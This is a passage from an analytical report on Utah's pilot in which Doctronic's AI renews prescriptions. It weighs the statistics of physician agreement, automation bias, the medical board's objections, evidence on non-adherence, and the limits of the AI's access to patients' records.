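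With ten times as many requests, the interval would shrink to about 90% to 92%. The real interval is probably a little wider than calculated, because many patients came back for a second drug. Two requests from one person share the same medical history and perhaps the same omissions, so they provide less information than requests from two different people.

Sample size is the least serious objection to the agreement rate. Doctronic could fairly reply that even 86% is high and that more requests will soon settle the exact figure. But the interval accounts only for chance. If the reviewers were too lenient, the agreement rate would still be too high in a larger sample.

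### What the absence of reported harm can rule out

A small sample is a bigger problem when the event is rare. About three months after the launch, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. If nothing goes wrong in a number of independent cases, the highest rate of harm reasonably consistent with that record is roughly three divided by the number of cases, an estimate known as the rule of three.

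The shortcut comes from calculating the chance of getting through *n* cases without serious harm. If each case has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting it at 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*. For 250 cases, *p* is 1.2%, or one serious harm in about 83 requests. If the true rate were that high, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in 250 cases.

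The 1.2% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. The limit is slightly too low for this pilot, since a renewal can only harm someone who receives it. If patients received 180 renewals, the limit rises to about 1.7%. The limit also assumes that someone would have noticed and reported each serious harm.

The state's best answer is that its experts and Doctronic kept many of the riskiest medicines off the formulary. It would be surprising if one in every 83 renewals of allergy pills or blood pressure tablets caused serious harm. The choice of drugs is a better reason to expect little harm than the pilot's short record. But it would apply equally to a careless system that renewed the same drugs, so it is not evidence that the AI makes good decisions.

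Doctronic would need about 3,000 renewals without an incident to rule out a serious harm rate above 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who each approve most requests will often agree even if neither reads the file. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, compares two judges' actual rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given how often each approves. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

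The published percentages are enough to calculate it, assuming that physicians who called an escalation "overly cautious" would have renewed the prescription. The table shows the results per 100 requests under that assumption.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would hold the request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

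The AI and the first physician made the same choice in about 85% of cases (65.5% + 19.3%). If the physicians had approved 74.2% of requests at random, they would have agreed with the AI about 61% of the time. Both would have chosen renewal in 53.4% of cases (0.72 × 0.742) and held the request in 7.2% (0.28 × 0.258). The actual rate was 24 percentage points higher, out of a possible 39, which gives a kappa of about 0.61. By a common rule of thumb, that is on the border between moderate and substantial agreement.

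The assumption affects kappa, which rises to about 0.74 if half of the "overly cautious" verdicts meant only that the AI should have asked another question before deciding. In those cases, the AI would have been right not to recommend renewal yet.

Under either assumption, the AI does some useful sorting. A program that recommended approving every request would have had an agreement rate of 74% under the first assumption, compared with the AI's 91%.

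The most important column for safety is the one for requests that a physician would hold, about 26 of every 100. The AI escalated 19 of these and recommended renewal for the other 6 or 7, so it missed about a quarter. The headline agreement rate obscures this because most requests are easy, and agreement on those raises the average.

A second physician accepted most of the renewals that the first one queried. If only the recommendations that neither physician accepted count as misses, the AI missed about 2 cases per 100 requests, or 10% of those that needed holding. But the press accounts don't mention a second review of the escalated requests, so this figure counts the two kinds of case by different rules. If a second physician had also cleared two-thirds of the escalated requests, the share that the AI missed would again be a quarter.

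### The effect of a selective second reading

Since second physicians apparently read only the disputed recommendations, the 97% leaves out any problems they would have found in the approved ones.

If second physicians had also read the approved cases and queried 9% of them, independently of the first physician's judgment, both would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations (0.91 × 0.91).

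This is probably a little harsh, because physicians tend to doubt the same cases. Second physicians shared the first physician's doubt in about a third of the disputed cases, far more than 9%. If they had reviewed every recommendation and queried 9%, 3 percentage points would have come from the disputed cases and 6 from cases the first physician had approved, so both physicians would have accepted 85%.

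So the agreement rate for the same recommendations might be 97%, 91% or about 85%, depending on whether the standard is approval by at least one of two physicians, by a single physician, or by both. Ordinary care requires only one physician's approval, so Doctronic can reasonably say that requiring two would hold the AI to a stricter standard than doctors face. By that standard, 97% is also too generous, because a patient whose doctor declines a renewal doesn't automatically get a second doctor who might approve it.

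### Do physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other?

The State of Utah told the medical board that physicians agree with each other about as often as they agree with the AI. The estimate above gives this some support. If two physicians would both approve 85% of the AI's recommendations and both query 3%, they would agree with each other on 88%, close to their 91% agreement with the AI.

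That estimate assumes that second physicians would have been as strict as the first across all cases, and it depends on very few disputes. In the illustrative sample of 250 requests, the first physician would have questioned 16 recommendations and the second would have accepted about 11 of them. The 95% interval for 11 out of 16 is 44% to 86%. Supporting a claim of equal agreement would require many more paired opinions.

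Even if the state is right, disagreements that count equally in an agreement rate can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Two physicians might disagree about whether a thyroid test from 14 months ago is recent enough, while the AI might disagree with a physician because it overlooked a new diagnosis of kidney disease.

Comparing the AI with physicians could also understate its performance. If the AI escalated a request because of a drug interaction that the reviewer missed, the reviewer might mark the escalation as overly cautious, which would lower the agreement rate. The rate therefore cannot show that the AI is better than a physician, even if it is.

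### What the reviewers knew

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare. They must have known the AI's decision, at least for escalations, since they couldn't have called an escalation overly cautious without knowing it happened. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered, as TechTarget noted, so they could share its mistakes.

Doctronic has a reasonable reply to the charge that its physicians had an interest in agreeing with the AI. Renewals go out under a licensed physician's name, so reviewers have good reason to be careful. They also disagreed with the AI in about 15 of every 100 requests, so they were not approving its every decision. In 9 of those 15, however, the physician thought the AI should have been more willing to renew, a change that would also save Doctronic money.

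The state's slides list third-party validation of Doctronic's reported data among the improvements to the pilot, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the state was bringing in outside evaluators. Validating the data could mean only confirming that Doctronic counted its physicians' verdicts correctly. Someone would also have to judge the cases again to find out whether the verdicts were right.

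### Experiments on automation bias

Knowing the AI's answer can influence a physician's decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little scrutiny. Researchers first noticed it in aviation, and experiments have since found it among doctors.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest studies, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

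| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't predict the size of the effect in Utah, because reading a mammogram is a different task from checking whether someone should stay on a statin. The researchers also invented the AI's suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong.

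Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chances of a right decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold). With wrong advice, they did significantly worse than with no advice. The review also found that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help.

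That finding about checking matters for Doctronic's reviewers because they may not have the records they need to check. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, but a physician who doubts a patient's account of her last potassium test needs the laboratory report, which may not be in the file.

*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites older evidence that wrong alerts in electronic prescribing software led clinicians to make more prescribing errors overall. In another older study it cites, clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. As a result, patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting in 10% of cases.

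However, doctors don't always follow AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study, found signs of overreliance but also cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 performed well alone in that trial, so some of the physicians presumably ignored good advice.

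A small amount of automation bias would be enough to change what Utah's results mean. Physicians who had not seen the AI's decision might, for example, have queried 15 of every 100 recommendations. If seeing it persuaded them to let 6 of those through, they would query 9, and the agreement rate would be the published 91%. Nobody knows whether this happened, because Doctronic has not reported a comparison with reviewers who could not see the AI's decision.

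The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, has urged the medical board to help preserve physician oversight. But because of automation bias, a physician's signature may protect patients less than it seems to. Some people see the same doubts about human checking as a reason to remove it. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in the medical journal JAMA that where an AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, human correction is likely to make it perform worse. Their argument applies only where the AI is already better, and Utah's figures can't show that because they treat the physician's answer as the right one.

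### The company's 2025 study

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was the urgent-care study by Hayat and colleagues, posted in June 2025. The results convinced Pavelle and Oskowitz that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and they impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic cited the study near the start of its proposal to the state.

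The researchers looked back at consecutive telehealth visits in which the AI, and then a board-certified clinician, assessed the patient. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, compared with 99.2% for treatment plans. Different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, so the plans can match even when the diagnoses differ. For example, a cold and a mild sinus infection might both call for rest, fluids and a painkiller.

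Doctronic told the state that the AI had no "clinical hallucinations", meaning it did not make up clinical findings. The company also said that experts reviewed the visits where the diagnoses differed and found that the AI did better in 36.1% of them.

All eight authors worked for Doctronic, and two founded it. They had a strong interest in the outcome and made choices that could affect it, such as using GPT-4 as the judge, though that doesn't make the results wrong. Automation bias may have raised the agreement here as well, because the clinicians had the AI's notes in advance.

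More importantly, urgent care tests a different skill than prescription renewal does. A patient with a sore throat has a new problem and can describe it, but someone who asks for more lisinopril may feel well, and the AI has to work out whether something has changed that the patient can't feel, such as a rising potassium level. The study didn't test whether the AI could decide if someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days, and it didn't follow patients long enough to find out what happened if they did.

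The study supports the claim that the AI can take a sensible medical history by text. Doctronic can argue more broadly that a system that diagnoses well should also manage renewals, because diagnosis is harder. But a renewal also depends on recognizing when the patient's answers are not enough. Physicians in the pilot asked for missing information, which suggests that the AI needs testing on this skill.

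### Who chose to use the service

In its memorandum, the Office gave "an unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason it could not yet judge safety with confidence. Self-selection means the people who chose to use the service may differ from those who did not. The early users may have been younger and healthier than most people on long-term medication, or comfortable typing out their medical history. Or they may have been people with no regular doctor, whose conditions nobody had checked for years.

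The agreement rate could change with the mix of users even if the AI stays the same. In an invented example, physicians agree with the AI's recommendations for 95% of patients with one well-controlled condition and 75% of patients with several. If 80% of users are in the first group, the overall rate is 91%. If more older patients join and the groups become equal in size, it drops to 85%.

The Office says its monitoring program is designed to address this gap. Monitoring will show how the AI performs for different kinds of users if the Office breaks the results down by age, condition and drug. It can't show how the AI would perform for people who don't use it, so someone would also need to compare users with other Utah patients who take the same medicines.

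### A study that could measure harm

The easiest improvement would be to have physicians review the existing cases again without seeing the AI's answer. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, so it could give outside physicians the files with the AI's decision removed. Two physicians would separately judge each request, including both those the AI recommended for renewal and those it escalated, and a third would settle any disagreement. At five minutes a file, 250 requests would take the first two physicians about 42 hours combined. This would produce an agreement rate free of automation bias and show how often physicians agree with each other.

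The outside physicians should then judge each request again using information the AI lacked, including the patient's laboratory results and notes from recent visits. The number of judgments they changed would show how often missing information had misled the AI and its reviewers together. The researchers could also add invented requests with known dangers, such as one from a patient whose kidney disease appears only in an answer to a follow-up question, so that they would know how many the AI should catch.

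Researchers could also test the AI without exposing patients to its decisions. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of medical systems that act with some independence, recommends "silent deployment", in which an AI makes decisions but nobody acts on them. It also recommends testing at independent institutions and comparing the AI with current practice. In Utah, patients at an ordinary clinic could answer the AI's questions while their own doctors decided on renewals as usual. Researchers could then look for cases in which the AI would have renewed a drug that the doctor stopped, and the reverse.

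None of this would measure harm directly, and a review of decisions can miss their effects on patients' health. For example, UCSF CODEX's *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI decision support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

Researchers need a comparison group to measure harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes the state's program as a way to test AI "in a controlled environment". The pilot has limits and monitoring, but no group of similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. Without one, nobody can tell whether a hospital visit after an AI renewal would have happened anyway.

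A randomized trial could invite people who had run out of refills and were willing to use the AI. Half would use it, and the rest would see their own doctor or, if they had none, a telehealth physician. Both groups would be volunteers, so self-selection would not distort the comparison, though it would still limit how far the results applied to other patients. Researchers would use hospital, pharmacy and insurance records to count serious drug reactions, emergency visits and days without medicine over at least six months. Patients whose requests the AI escalated to a doctor would still count as part of the AI group, because a long wait for the doctor could also do harm.

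The trial might favor the AI, if its questions catch problems that busy clinics miss. The agreement rates can't reveal that benefit either.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the early pilot. Suppose 1% of patients who renewed prescriptions in the usual way had a serious drug-related problem within 90 days. If the AI was equally safe, researchers would need about 1,550 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that it added no more than one percentage point to that rate. To rule out an increase of half a point, they would need about 6,200 in each. Under the contract, Phases One and Two together cover 1,250 patients, all of whom use the AI.

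## Does renewing a prescription need a physician's judgement?

A large trial could show whether AI renewals harm more patients than ordinary renewals do. Utah's medical board objects on more basic grounds, because its members regard every renewal as a medical decision and think the state arranged for software to make such decisions without first asking its own clinical advisers.

### The board's letter and the state's reply

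The Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote in its letter of 20 April 2026 that each refill, its word for a renewal, requires reassessing the patient. The clinician should look for side effects, new drug interactions and conditions that make the drug unsafe, and may need to adjust the dose. Without this check, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion, and to have people with medical backgrounds review every future proposal before launch. It accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to protect patients. The board did not oppose AI in medicine, and it offered to help the Office find safe ways to use it.

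Boyd had heard much of this at the board's March meeting, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Several members told him that renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient was essentially practising medicine without a license. Alan Smith, the board's chair, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths". Boyd said individual physicians could not opt out of the program, because Doctronic offers the service directly to patients, who choose whether to use it.

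Boyd and Steinagel replied to the letter on 21 April. Their main argument was that a physician reviews every renewal in Phase One. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome, and said the Office could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The department separately told KUER that state law did not require it to consult the board, and that the board's concerns seemed "rooted in misperceptions".

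The outside vetting is hard to assess because Boyd and Steinagel did not give the reviewers' overall conclusions, and the department did not immediately answer KUER's questions about them. A specialist can suggest improvements to a plan and still think it unwise. The Associated Press reported in July that the five-member body overseeing the program consists of AI specialists and has no doctors.

The two sides' medical arguments are closer than their letters suggest. Without denying that a renewal calls for reassessment, Boyd and Steinagel wrote that the AI must carry out a comprehensive one in every phase, mirroring how a clinician decides. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes routine renewals on its page about the pilot as "administrative work that often slows down clinics". The state can't rely fully on both descriptions. If each renewal needs a comprehensive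 medical assessment, the state has accepted the board's premise and has to show that software can carry out that assessment. The physician's review is a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it doesn't resolve the board's worry about the later phases.

### The open-meetings dispute

The state also objected to how the board had acted. In a footnote, Boyd and Steinagel wrote that such letters may only result from public meetings, and that doing business outside them sidesteps the intent of Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act. The law is meant to make public bodies deliberate and decide in the open.

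The complaint was awkward because the people it was addressed to said the state had left them out. Smith has said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports in January. The complaint also had no bearing on whether the board was right about renewals.

According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), state staff explained the Act, including its exception for emergencies, to board members on 21 May. The members then voted unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it into the record. The minutes do not include a finding on whether the board had broken the law in April.

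The 14-member board split over the letter. Eleven of its 12 clinicians signed, and neither of its two public members did. Both public members explained their reasons at the May meeting, but the minutes don't include them.

Public Citizen (2026), a national consumer group, backed the board's call for suspension in a 13 May letter to Boyd. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, also told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the program. He feared that it would harm patients and produce data too poor to learn from.

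### What the American College of Physicians wants first

On 25 June the American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, including 1,827 in Utah, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without much stronger evidence. It argued that a clinician handling a renewal request may notice that the patient is getting worse. For example, someone who asks for a new reliever inhaler twice as often as before may have poorly controlled asthma.

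Before an AI is given any autonomy, the College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from ordinary clinics, with patients who resemble the wider population. It wants researchers to look for problems the AI missed, medication errors, and renewals it wrongly approved or denied, and to check whether historically underserved groups fare worse. It also wants a system for reporting harm and near misses, and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. The College does not accept agreement rates as sufficient proof of safety.

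Utah could meet most of these demands with studies like those described earlier. The demands are stricter than any a doctor's office has to meet for its own renewals, but it is fair to ask more of a company that wants to replace the usual check.

The College also wants "appropriate physician oversight" to accompany autonomous renewals even after the evidence is available, and its general policy is that AI should complement physicians' judgment, not replace it. It does not specify whether reviewing a sample of renewals, as in Phase Three, would be enough. If the College means that a physician must approve each renewal when it is made, no study could change its position.

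### The case for automating renewals

Supporters of the pilot can accept the board's description of a good renewal and still argue that few patients get one. For *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (2021), Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues watched five Finnish doctors renew prescriptions and then held group discussions with seven others. The doctors wanted to treat renewals as decisions about therapy, but said renewing could become a technical task when they had many requests and little time. They had to search several databases for a patient's history, and the medication list was rarely up to date.

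Twelve doctors in one municipality can't represent all of primary care, and the researchers did not measure harm. But their account fits the Office's description of renewals in the United States. Logan, Conboy and colleagues (2026) write in *A better system* that the avoidable harm from poorly monitored repeat prescriptions has been known for decades and has proved difficult to prevent. Software can give every patient the same questions, however many requests came in that day.

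The Finnish doctors also considered some drugs, such as antihistamines and paracetamol, harmless enough to renew with little monitoring. Knowing the patient made renewal easier too. They would renew even warfarin, a blood thinner, without a special check-up for someone who had regular follow-up visits and blood tests. Doctronic can account for differences in risk between drugs by choosing carefully which ones it renews. It has no equivalent of a doctor who has known the patient for years, but a covering clinician may not know the patient either.

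Utah's shortage of primary care strengthens the argument. The state office that reviews professional licensing reported in preliminary findings from May that primary care physicians per head fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024, while specialists per head rose by 18% (OPLR, 2026). Utah has about 7 full-time primary care physicians for every 10,000 people, but Tooele County and the three counties of the Uintah Basin area have only about 3.

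Federal projections cited by OPLR suggest that Utah has 65% of the primary care physicians it needs in 2026 and will have 58% in 2038. In general internal medicine, whose doctors treat many adults with long-term conditions, the figure for 2026 is 46%. The office thinks licensing reform can do little about this.

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants fill part of the gap. When OPLR includes those who work in primary care, Utah has about 80% of the clinicians it needs, rising to 83% by 2038. A patient who needs a renewal is therefore somewhat better off than the physician figures imply. The shortfall is still large, and the statewide figure doesn't show whether a patient in Tooele can get an appointment before the tablets run out.

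The largest gap in the board's argument is that its letter did not discuss patients who go without a drug while they wait for a renewal. When the Finnish doctors lacked the information to monitor a drug properly, they had to decide whether renewing it anyway was riskier than leaving the patient without it.

### Where the national estimates come from

The state and Doctronic also point to the national harm from non-adherence (not taking medicines as prescribed). The Office puts this at 125,000 deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in costs a year. Both figures have been repeated for years, but the evidence for them is much weaker than their familiarity suggests.

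Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that helps patients keep taking their medicines, tried to find the source for the deaths attributed to non-adherence. In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), she describes following citations from paper to paper until she reached a federal report on death statistics. The report did not mention non-adherence. She had expected this because the report drew on death certificates, where doctors cannot list non-adherence as a cause of death.

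Firlik put the figure in her company's investor presentation anyway, partly because her competitors used it, but she has since stopped. She thinks the true number may well be higher, though that is a guess. Others have kept repeating the claim. Harvard Health's *Heart medications help only if you take them* (2012) gave the figures for deaths and costs together, and AJMC (2026) repeated both in May.

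The cost estimates can be traced to sources that measured different things. The Task Force for Compliance's *Noncompliance with Medications* (1994), published by the National Pharmaceutical Council, a drug industry research group, put the cost at up to $100 billion. That total included lost productivity at work as well as health care. The upper estimate, about $290 billion or 13% of all US health spending, came from NEHI, a health policy institute, according to Health Populi.

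A 2012 review in a leading medical journal put the annual cost of non-adherence at $100 billion to $289 billion. Pharmacy Times' *Does Nonadherence Really Cost the Health Care System $300 Billion Annually?* points out that the reviewers were repeating estimates from earlier papers, not calculating their own. In 2018, researchers who updated one line of this work arrived at $528 billion and about 276,000 deaths a year. They warned that others had widely misdescribed such estimates as the cost of non-adherence, when the totals cover every way drug treatment goes wrong, including when a doctor chooses the wrong drug or dose. Their model also relies on expert opinion for how often each kind of failure occurs, because they found no published data to replace it.

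An AI that renews prescriptions unchanged cannot fix a wrong dose. The board fears that Utah's pilot will perpetuate this kind of error, which accounts for part of the $528 billion.

Even good data on non-adherence can overstate the benefit of taking medicine, because people who take their tablets faithfully also tend to look after themselves in other ways. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, describes this "healthy adherer" effect. In a heart drug trial analyzed in 1980, patients who reliably took the drug lived longer than those who didn't, but so did patients who reliably took a placebo. In a study of people with diabetes, 5.9% of those with poor adherence died, compared with 4.0% of the others. Some of that difference would probably remain even if everyone took their medicine.

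Non-adherence hurts people. Missed blood pressure tablets, for example, can lead to strokes. But the national estimates of the deaths it causes are too uncertain to show how much Utah would gain, which also depends on how many missed doses faster renewals could prevent.

### How many missed doses come from late renewals

Doctronic calls failure to get a renewal in time "one of the most common reasons people miss doses". The best evidence for this is a 2012 analysis by Express Scripts, a company that manages drug benefits. Express Scripts attributed 39% of non-adherence to forgetting a dose and another 30% to forgetting to collect a refill or putting off a renewal (Reese, 2012, *Forgetfulness cripples drug adherence*).

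The share due to late renewals is therefore at most 30%, at least for those patients. The 30% includes people who had refills left and never collected them, and people who put off asking for a renewal. A shortage of doctors does not explain all of the delays in the second group. A four-minute form might still help people who procrastinate more than a phone call to a clinic would, so Doctronic could reasonably claim to help in some of these cases.

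Other surveys give lower or less specific figures. Independent Women's *AI Aided Prescription Renewal Pilot Project Covers Safety Bases* (2026), an article advocating for the pilot, cites a poll in which 20% of patients who had not taken their medication on schedule had a gap because they renewed too late. This figure counts patients rather than missed doses, and someone who ran out for three days might have forgotten many more tablets over the year.

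*Relationship between Medication Use and Cardiovascular Disease Health Outcomes* reports that 47% of participants in the Jackson Heart Study, a long-running US study of heart disease, blamed hurry and forgetting for not taking their medicine, while just over 20% said it was not available to them. Participants could give more than one reason. A drug can be unavailable because the prescription has expired, the pharmacy has run out or a bill is unpaid.

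The most direct evidence comes from Finland. *Pharmacy Customers' Experiences With Electronic Prescriptions* reports that 49 of 628 people who had renewed through a pharmacy, or 7.8%, had problems. Only some of the 49 had run out of medicine, and others complained of long waits or technical faults. Finland is an easier setting than Utah, though, since prescriptions there usually last two years and all residents use one national system.

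A renewal service also cannot help people who never start taking a drug. About one in five new prescriptions in the United States is never filled, according to Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017), in *CDC Grand Rounds*. Late renewals probably account for a meaningful share of missed doses, though well below the 30% ceiling, and the share may be higher among Utahns who have no regular doctor. Those patients are the strongest reason to run the pilot, so the state should find out how many of the pilot's users have no regular doctor.

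### Renewals without a physician

Many American clinics already let nurses or pharmacists approve renewals by following a protocol, a set of written rules for each drug that physicians have agreed on. At Sharp Rees-Stealy, a California medical group, a pharmacy team handled 80% of the refill requests it covered after the group wrote 16 protocols for different diseases, according to Pharmacy Times' *Electronic Medication Refill System Can Improve Pharmacy Services*.

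Some health systems go further and delegate renewals to pharmacy technicians, who have much less clinical training than nurses or pharmacists. *Centralized Refill Renewals in a Large Healthcare System* describes a team of 19 technicians, 10 nurses and 5 pharmacists in which the technicians can approve or deny requests under a protocol. When they cannot approve a request, they put it on hold and ask questions.

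These arrangements weaken the claim that a physician has to think about each renewal. Physicians use their judgment to set the rules beforehand, and staff send the exceptions back to them. Doctronic's AI could be seen as filling the same role as the staff. But the technicians work inside a health system that holds the patient's chart, while Doctronic's AI depends much more on what the patient reports. The clinics also know their own protocols, whereas Doctronic's rules are not public.

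The reported studies are less helpful on how often a careful review finds a problem. In *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic* (Prudencio and Kim, 2021), 35 pharmacy students checked renewal requests before passing them to the patients' own clinicians. Over nearly two years, the students made 184 recommendations to improve treatment, and the clinicians accepted 128 (70%).

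This supports the board's view that a renewal is a chance to improve a patient's treatment, and it shows that someone other than a physician can spot that chance. An AI limited to renewing the same drug at the same dose could escalate such cases only if it recognized them. The 184 recommendations can't be compared with Doctronic's escalations because they are a count, not a rate.

Drug Topics (2023) described a service run by two pharmacists and three technicians. All the primary care physicians surveyed said the service had reduced burnout and improved care, while only 75% said the pharmacists' recommendations had helped close gaps in care. Physicians' opinions are useful for judging workload but can't establish that patients did better.

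There is some stronger evidence for pharmacists. *Repeat prescribing of medications* cites a 2001 randomized trial that compared a pharmacist's medication review with a general practice's normal review, and showed that pharmacists could run effective consultations with elderly patients. The studies it covers suggest that problems may decline when a pharmacist both reads the clinical record and interviews the patient. Doctronic's AI interviews the patient, but how much of the clinical record it can review depends on which records it can access.

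Software has also helped with renewals in a more modest role. The California Health Care Foundation's *Putting Refill Automation Tech to the Test in the Safety Net* (2019) describes Charlie, a program used in clinics that serve mainly low-income patients. Charlie could identify overdue laboratory tests and visits, but the clinics still needed staff to arrange them and patients to attend. In Utah, an AI might correctly escalate a request because a kidney test is overdue, but the patient might still have no local clinic that can do the test soon.

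These results make it hard to defend requiring a physician for every renewal, because trained staff with good rules and records can evidently handle much of the work. None of the results shows that patients do as well with an AI as with a physician.

### How much a physician's check is worth

The board and the state disagree partly about facts. The board thinks reassessment often turns up something important, while the state expects most requests to be routine. The pilot's results partly support both views. Reviewing physicians would have cleared about three-quarters of requests as they stood, but they also queried 6 or 7 in every 100 that the AI would have renewed. Nobody has reported how many of those queries prevented harm.

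An invented example shows why that number matters. Suppose that among 10,000 renewals the AI would have sent, a physician's check stops 10 that would have caused serious harm. Waiting for the physician, however, leaves 500 patients without their tablets for a few days. The check prevents more serious harm than it causes if the gap seriously harms fewer than 10 of those 500 patients, or 2%.

For a cholesterol tablet, the risk from a few missed days is surely far below 2%, so the physician's check is worth the wait. For a drug that prevents seizures, the risk could be higher. If the physician stopped only one harmful renewal in 10,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and the case for the check would be much weaker. Better data on missed problems and delays could settle much of this question for each drug.

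### Who should bear the risk

People could agree on all those numbers and still disagree about the pilot. Smith fears deaths from bad renewals, which a coroner or a lawyer might trace to a decision that the state allowed. Someone who has a stroke after running out of tablets is less likely to be counted, as Firlik's search through the death statistics showed. Officials and doctors naturally worry more about harm they can be blamed for, but a stroke is just as bad for the patient whether it follows a bad renewal or a missed one.

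The benefits and risks also vary by patient. A patient with an attentive doctor gains some convenience from Doctronic but may lose a useful check. Someone without a doctor gains much more, because the alternative may be no renewal at all. Boyd answers that patients can choose for themselves. This is somewhat persuasive, since adults make riskier choices about their health every day, but patients can't weigh the danger of an overdue blood test if nobody has told them about it.

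The board is right that money could distort the choice, but this is true on both sides. Doctronic profits if regulators trust its software, and physicians who charge for visits profit when a renewal requires one. Knowing who profits doesn't help the state decide how much danger from missed problems to accept in exchange for fewer gaps in treatment.

Utah's lawmakers already let pharmacists supply 30 days of a drug without the prescriber's approval, under the emergency refill rule. A 30-day renewal by AI would be a fairly small step beyond that, especially for a low-risk drug. With a 90-day renewal, an unnoticed problem could continue for three times as long, though the patient would also have more time to find a doctor.

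## What can the AI not see, and which drugs need extra checks?

A problem can go unnoticed throughout a 90-day renewal partly because Doctronic's AI has so little of the patient's history. It has a list of prescriptions from Surescripts and whatever the patient types. It does not routinely have the patient's electronic health record, which contains test results, diagnoses and visit notes. Critics of the pilot have objected to this gap, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded in its memorandum of 6 May. The office considered whether to require access to those records for the pilot and proposed new rules for several of the riskier drugs.

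### What a fill history leaves out

Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed 10 milligrams of lisinopril in March and again in June. A long gap between fills suggests that the patient stopped taking the drug, and a new prescription from another doctor may explain a new symptom. But the Surescripts data doesn't show whether the drug is working or still safe. The Office describes the health record as "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data as "a fill record".

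Kidney function is one example of what the AI can miss. The kidneys clear the diabetes drug metformin from the body, so it can build up in someone whose kidneys are failing. Early kidney disease usually causes no symptoms, so a patient could answer all of the AI's questions honestly without revealing it. The patient's health record may contain a blood test that shows signs of the disease.

Blood pressure readings from several visits can show that a dose that once suited a patient now lowers their blood pressure too much. A new diagnosis can also affect whether a drug should be renewed. Some antidepressants, for example, can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and some patients won't mention that diagnosis to a chatbot.

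Drugs that a doctor has stopped are especially hard for the AI to detect. Suppose a hospital takes a patient off a blood pressure tablet after a fall. The discharge summary will explain the decision, but the old prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data. Stopping a drug doesn't create a new prescription, so the AI's check for newer ones would find nothing.

### How much other prescribers see

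The Office's main reply to the critics is that many American prescribers don't see the full record either. About 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic record systems in 2021, but these systems often don't share information with one another. Emergency doctors may rely on Surescripts or the patient's memory. Telehealth and covering clinicians often renew drugs after little or no review of the patient's records.

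The Office's best precedent for decisions made without a health record is the emergency refill by a pharmacist. Most states let pharmacists supply some medicine based on the dispensing history alone if they can't reach the prescriber. People often call these rules "Kevin's Law", after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with diabetes who died after his prescription expired and he couldn't get more insulin. Arizona and Oklahoma allow such refills only in a declared emergency. Utah has its own rule allowing 30-day emergency refills, so the state already accepts some decisions of this kind.

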